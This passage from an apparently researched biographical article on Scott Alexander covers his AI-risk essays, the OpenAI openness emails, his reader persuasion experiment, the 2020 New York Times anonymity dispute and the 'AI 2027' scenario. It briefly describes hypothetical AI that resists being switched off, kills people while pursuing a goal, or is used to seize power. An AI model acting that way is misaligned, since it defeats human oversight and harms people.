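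The essay's argument therefore depends on a hard takeoff being reasonably likely, and Alexander argued for this more fully than he had in "Meditations on Moloch". Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Perhaps the hard part is reaching the intelligence of a cow, and the rest is mostly adding neurons, which is easier in a computer than in a skull that has to fit through a birth canal. The comparison is suggestive, but much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from accumulated knowledge, while brains changed little. So far AI has also improved through a long series of models from several competing companies, which looks more like Alexander's slow case.

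He was quick to dismiss the opposite danger, that a company could gain too much power through AI. Governments break up monopolies, he argued, and an AI that could defeat an army before anyone reacted would itself imply a fast takeoff. He also doubted that Google's co-founder Larry Page would be a worse ruler than some existing ones if the company secretly took over the world. He took the danger more seriously in his *Superintelligence FAQ* the following year, warning that Google's chief executive could order a perfectly obedient AI to seize the world.

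Alexander suspected that OpenAI's founders understood all this and had acted out of desperation, because rival teams were racing ahead and being cautious would have meant falling behind. This is a multipolar trap. He closed with the fear that humanity would "blunder our way into extinction" because cooperation was too hard.

### "Totally OK to not share the science"

OpenAI's founders at least received the essay. On 2 January 2016 Musk got an email warning that publishing everything was no panacea and might increase the danger, with a link to Alexander's post for the more obvious arguments. He forwarded the email to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the thread with the sender's name blacked out. An unredacted copy in Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that republishes court records, identifies the sender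 as Demis Hassabis, co-founder of OpenAI's direct competitor DeepMind.

Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied within an hour. He correctly summarized Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He did not dispute it, and wrote that as AI came closer, it would "make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

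OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post of 5 March 2024 defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, to try to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to publish everything. The quotation left out Sutskever's next remark, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

The emails prove that Alexander's argument reached the people it was about within three weeks, but they are poor evidence that it changed those people's plans. Their private plan had always been more cautious than the public promise that Alexander attacked. In June 2015 Altman had already told Musk that they would need to keep discussing what to publish, and in November he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

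### An experiment on readers

By 2016 Alexander was writing a persuasive essay of his own and wondered whether such essays worked. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* he invited all his readers to take part, especially those who thought AI risk was stupid. He assigned each participant one of five texts based on the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk: a long article from the blog Wait But Why, essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen, and a draft of Alexander's "Superintelligence FAQ". The fifth was a placebo, an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether the universe is a simulation.

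In the FAQ, Alexander argued that AI could go from the level of a dull human to far beyond Einstein within years or even days. He wrote that a machine told to cure cancer might do so by killing everyone, and would resist being switched off. He thought the best solution would be an AI that shared human morality, because a clever enough machine would find loopholes in any list of rules.

Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they were given. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* he reported that average concern about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by 0.5 points. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in their effect. Readers were least convinced that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year, rating this claim 4.8 beforehand and 5.2 afterwards.

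The rise of 0.5 compares people before and after reading, so it cannot on its own show that the essays caused the change. Answering questions about AI might also make people more concerned. The comparison with the placebo group is better evidence because people were randomly assigned what to read. That difference was statistically significant, but Alexander gave its size only in a chart. It must have been under one point, because the averages of all five groups lay between 5 and 6.

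After a month about two-thirds of the effect remained, and each AI essay's group was still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. But by one commenter's count, participation had fallen 35%, from 3,627 to 2,347, and the commenter suggested that people who disliked the subject had dropped out. Alexander answered that the original rise had happened within a single sitting, before anyone could leave. His answer applies to the original rise of 0.5 but not to the two-thirds figure, which would be too high if unconvinced readers were the ones who dropped out. The form he posted with *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* also had no option at first for people with birth dates ending in 8, who made up half of the placebo group, though he soon fixed it.

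Another commenter, suntzuanime, thought some readers might have given higher ratings out of politeness to a writer they loved. Alexander had tried to limit this by asking only half the readers for a rating beforehand, so the other half had no earlier number to raise. Suntzuanime replied that people could still endorse a claim more readily because someone was trying to persuade them of it. The obvious test would have been for a less popular host to repeat the study.

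The audience was also unusual, since 60% knew the debate fairly well and only about 2% had never heard of it. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about complete newcomers. Those with "a little familiarity" moved by 0.8 points, which Alexander did not consider very different from 0.5. The experiment's effect was small compared with one result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), where a single openly persuasive chatbot conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points, although the topics and measures differ.

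A later poll of the American public gives a better idea of how outsiders respond. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, respondents estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one short argument and estimated again. About 65% did not change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The argument from expert opinion, the kind Alexander had used in 2015, did worst. A reader of the poll plausibly suggested that this was because the argument mentioned experts who put the risk of extinction at 5%, while the respondents' average estimate before reading anything was 24%.

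## The deletion in 2020 and the dispute with the New York Times

The blog's following in the technology industry drew interest from the national press. By the start of June 2020, Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, was asking members of the rationalist community for interviews. One of Alexander's readers had suggested the story. According to Alexander, Metz said it would be a mostly positive piece about the blog as a gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of others on some aspects of the coronavirus.

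Alexander and Metz never did an interview. Alexander told the Washington Free Beacon that he began by asking whether the article would include his real name. He blogged under his first and middle names, and he wanted Metz to leave out his surname too. Metz consulted his editor and told Alexander that the paper could not publish the story without it. Alexander then told the *Times* that he would delete the blog unless it promised not to name him, and gave it about a day to decide.

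Alexander carried out the threat on the evening of Monday 22 June 2020, removing 1,557 posts from a site that drew about 20,000 visits a day. Some accounts give the date as 23 June, probably because many readers found out the next morning, but the Free Beacon and The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* put the deletion on Monday. In the one post he left up, Alexander (2020) apologized to his readers, explained his reasons, and asked readers to complain politely to Metz's editor. About 513,000 people read the post.

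Supporters organized a petition urging the *Times* to respect Alexander's request. It gathered more than 6,000 signatures within days and eventually about 7,500. The signatories included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt, the philosopher Peter Singer, the economist Scott Sumner and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Many readers cancelled their subscriptions to the paper. Alexander had asked people to be polite, but some were not. Metz later wrote that he woke the next morning to "a torrent of online abuse", and that readers of the blog had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

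The *Times* published no article that summer. In July Alexander put the old posts back online with comments switched off. In September he told readers that he had heard nothing from the paper, that hostile strangers were posting his surname all over Twitter, and that he no longer expected to stay anonymous. On 21 January 2021 he launched Astral Codex Ten on Substack, a platform that lets writers sell subscriptions. He ended his first post, *Still Alive*, by giving his full name, Scott Siskind. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on 13 February.

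### Whether readers needed the name

Alexander gave three reasons for keeping his surname out of the paper. Psychiatrists try not to let patients know much about them, and his patients could have used his name to find his opinions online. He had received death threats. He also feared for his job, with some cause. The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (2020) recounts his claim that an angry reader had posed as a dissatisfied patient and contacted his clinic to get him fired.

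A *Times* spokeswoman would not discuss an unpublished story and did not say why the blogger's surname was relevant. She said only that when the paper reports on newsworthy or influential people, it aims to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can".

Critics replied that the *Times* respected pseudonyms when it wanted to. Rothschild (2020), in *Doxxing Scott Alexander is Profoundly Illiberal*, counted more than 1,500 mentions of the artist Banksy that did not give his real name. ("Doxxing" means publishing someone's identity against their wishes.) A better comparison is Virgil Texas, a co-host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House, because he, like Alexander, was a subject of an article and not just a source. The *Times* had called him by his pseudonym in a profile of the show in February 2020. A commenter known as "bean" said that Metz had readily agreed to use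 his pseudonym in the Slate Star Codex story.

Nobody outside the paper established what the rule was. Four *Times* journalists wrote to Alexander with four different explanations of it. He concluded that there was probably a guideline that some editors followed more strictly than others, and that he had been unlucky. Rothschild theorized that the paper wanted to force Alexander to choose between his practice and his writing, but the only evidence he offered was the inconsistency, which careless editing would explain just as well.

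The most cautious outside view was Jackson's (2020) *New Statesman* article, *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?* Jackson found it hard to see how the name could be important enough to justify the possible harm. But he pointed out that the public had only Alexander's account of the conversations, and that people who trusted it mostly did so because they already knew him or his work. Jackson also found the surname in about 30 minutes, and thought many people would need less than five.

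That last point is weaker than it looks, because Jackson started from the blog and searched for the name, while Alexander worried mainly about patients and employers who would start from the name and find the blog. He had blogged under his real name years earlier, until an interviewer for a job he badly wanted found the blog and asked whether it made him unprofessional. He didn't get the job. Since then he had tried to keep a quick search for his name from leading to his writing, and an article in the *Times* naming him would have ended that.

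Alexander later conceded in *Still Alive* that anonymity, though it let him "feel safe and comfortable", probably wasn't necessary to keep him alive, and that his death threats were nothing unusual. He apologized for giving the *Times* so little warning and for sending hundreds or thousands of emails to one editor's inbox. But he still thought a newspaper should have to show why the public needs a name, whereas the *Times* had expected him to prove that he deserved an exception.

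Will Wilkinson, a writer who had written for the *Times* and had friends in the rationalist community, rejected this. He argued that people behave more responsibly when they speak under their own names, and that a real right to anonymity would mean punishing others for stating facts. His second argument works against a legal right, but Alexander was mostly defending a norm, which editors could follow without any law.

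Gideon Lewis-Kraus left out Alexander's real surname in his long article on the affair, which appeared in the *New Yorker* on 9 July 2020. The economist David Friedman, a regular commenter on the blog, called the article "perceptive, reasonably fair" in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, although it was hard on Alexander's supporters. Lewis-Kraus thought the idea that anyone senior at the *Times* would order an attack on a niche blogger was "ludicrous". He also thought prominent technology investors had made Alexander "a mascot and a martyr" in their own quarrel with the press. Lewis-Kraus had until recently written for the *Times*'s magazine, so he knew how its stories came about but was not a complete outsider.

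### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

After Alexander published his own name, the dispute shifted to what Metz had written. Metz called the blog "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and thought it worth understanding because technology companies' decisions "eventually affect millions". He wrote that its discussions attracted an unusually wide range of people, and quoted Friedman praising their civility. He added that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists".

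Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* objected that Metz had hardly begun to prove this. It said his main evidence was that the blog linked to the site of Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings on race appeal to white nationalists. Wilkinson, who had known several of the people involved for years, thought Metz had a point. He wrote that the neoreactionary Curtis Yarvin did spend time around the community, though not at its centre. It is therefore plausible that some far-right readers took part, but Metz did not indicate how many there were among the blog's thousands of readers.

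The claim about influence has a similar gap. Sam Altman's praise, which Metz quoted, shows that important people read the blog, but not that they took their politics from it. Boing Boing (2021) considered the links between technology magnates and the far right a serious subject, but called the attempt to put Slate Star Codex at the center of them "wild and tenuous". Other critics noted that the big technology companies had backed Black Lives Matter and had just banned Donald Trump from their platforms. That reply is weaker now, since several leading investors and executives supported Trump in 2024, but nobody has shown that the blog influenced their choice.

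Alexander answered four charges in *Statement on New York Times Article*. The most serious was about race. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and identified Murray by his book *The Bell Curve*, which connected race with IQ. In the next sentence, Metz added that another post mentioned Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Alexander replied that the first post was about poverty. He had agreed with Murray that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky could not simply learn to code, and that a guaranteed basic income would help more. In the paragraph he quotes, Alexander denies that heredity explains all differences between classes, but he does not mention race.

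Alexander has the stronger case. Anyone who read the two sentences together would assume that he had sided with Murray on race, and the post about poverty is not evidence that he had. Metz still defended the passage three years later. In ZMD's *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, he said that "the Charles Murray stuff" was part of what went on at the blog and in the community. That may be a good reason to cover the subject, but it doesn't make the post about poverty a good example.

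Alexander's complaint about feminism is less convincing. Metz wrote that Alexander had described "some feminists as something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander answered that he had said this in 2014 about a specific group, whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that he had since crossed the sentence out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. "Some feminists" accurately describes a specific group of feminists, but Metz left out Alexander's accusation against them and the fact that he had withdrawn the insult.

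Alexander also denied being a bad ally to women in technology. He had written that women are scarce there mainly because they lose interest early, citing high-school computer science classes that are already about 80% male, the same as the big companies. He added that he had found no average difference in ability. The journalist Elizabeth Spiers, in *My New Band Is*, replied that peer pressure and a lack of role models also put girls off, and that adults punish them more for failing. The classroom figure can't settle the disagreement because it shows when the gap appears but not why.

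Metz connected Alexander to right-wing figures in Silicon Valley such as the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander agreed that they shared acquaintances, but said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. He had written a 30,000-word condemnation of another man Metz named. He was a Democrat and had voted for Joe Biden.

### Retaliation or ordinary journalism

Alexander believed that the *Times* had misrepresented him to punish him for his protest. His evidence was that people "in the know" had warned him to expect it. Three weeks earlier, when he thought the paper had dropped the story, he had told readers that their conspiracy theories were false and that he had "no remaining beef" with the paper.

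Spiers found the idea absurd. She had co-founded Gawker, a news site that went out of business after Thiel secretly paid for a lawsuit against it, and she had read Slate Star Codex with some pleasure. She wrote that in 17 years in journalism she had only once seen an editor order a deliberately negative piece, a tiny item of celebrity gossip. She argued that reporters have other stories to write and families to think about, and that people who have never been in the news tend to mistake criticism for malice. She is probably right about most reporters and subjects, but her argument fits Metz less well, because few subjects bring a reporter so much abuse.

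Wilkinson started from that abuse. He asked readers to imagine a reporter who plans an ordinary article, sees its subject delete his own website and then becomes the target of a mob. The reporter would naturally wonder what the man was hiding and look for posts that patients might find offensive. Wilkinson admitted that he was guessing at Metz's thoughts. If he was right, Metz need not have chosen his topics out of malice, but the Murray passage is still misleading.

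In *The Framers and the Framed*, the essayist Tanner Greer, who had helped organize a petition for Alexander, argued that the article misrepresented the blog but called talk of a "hit job" silly. In his view, a hurried reporter who expects an internet subculture to be sinister will pick out whatever fits that expectation, without meaning any harm. He blamed the *Times* for deciding on its narratives in advance, and cited a former editor's description of reporters hunting for stories to match them. Greer also noted that the blog's readers had mostly accepted the *New Yorker* article as fair, including its criticisms, which suggests that they wanted accuracy more than flattery. His explanation accounts for the errors without assuming a secret plan, and nothing that has come out since makes that assumption necessary.

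### Astral Codex Ten and "AI 2027"

Astral Codex Ten has much the same mixture of posts as the old blog, and the main difference is how Alexander makes a living. Slate Star Codex earned some money from advertisements and donations, while its successor sells subscriptions, though most posts are free. Alexander left his job before the launch, partly because strangers were already calling his employer to try to get him fired, and opened his own small practice. He also started an annual contest for readers' book reviews.

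In April 2025 Alexander and four co-authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. Alexander mainly turned the team's forecasts into a readable narrative. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, and a small group of people keeps control. The first ending is a multipolar trap much like those in "Meditations on Moloch", but it ends with a hard takeoff.

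The forecasts have since moved in both directions. AI 2027 used 2027 as a likely year, not a midpoint, and some contributors expected to wait longer. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own estimate as "around 2030". By late 2026 members of the group had returned their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The two milestones differ, but a change of about three years within twelve months suggests that the scenario is more useful for showing how events might unfold than for predicting when.

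Alexander's standing has since grown. In a March 2026 essay for *Harper's*, Sam Kriss, who is not a follower, called him "a titanic figure in this scene". Kriss wrote that many fans, some of them extremely powerful in Silicon Valley, consider Alexander "the most significant intellectual of our time". He joked that Alexander could easily start a cult, but described him as "almost comically gentle" in person. Alexander's readers now hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities.
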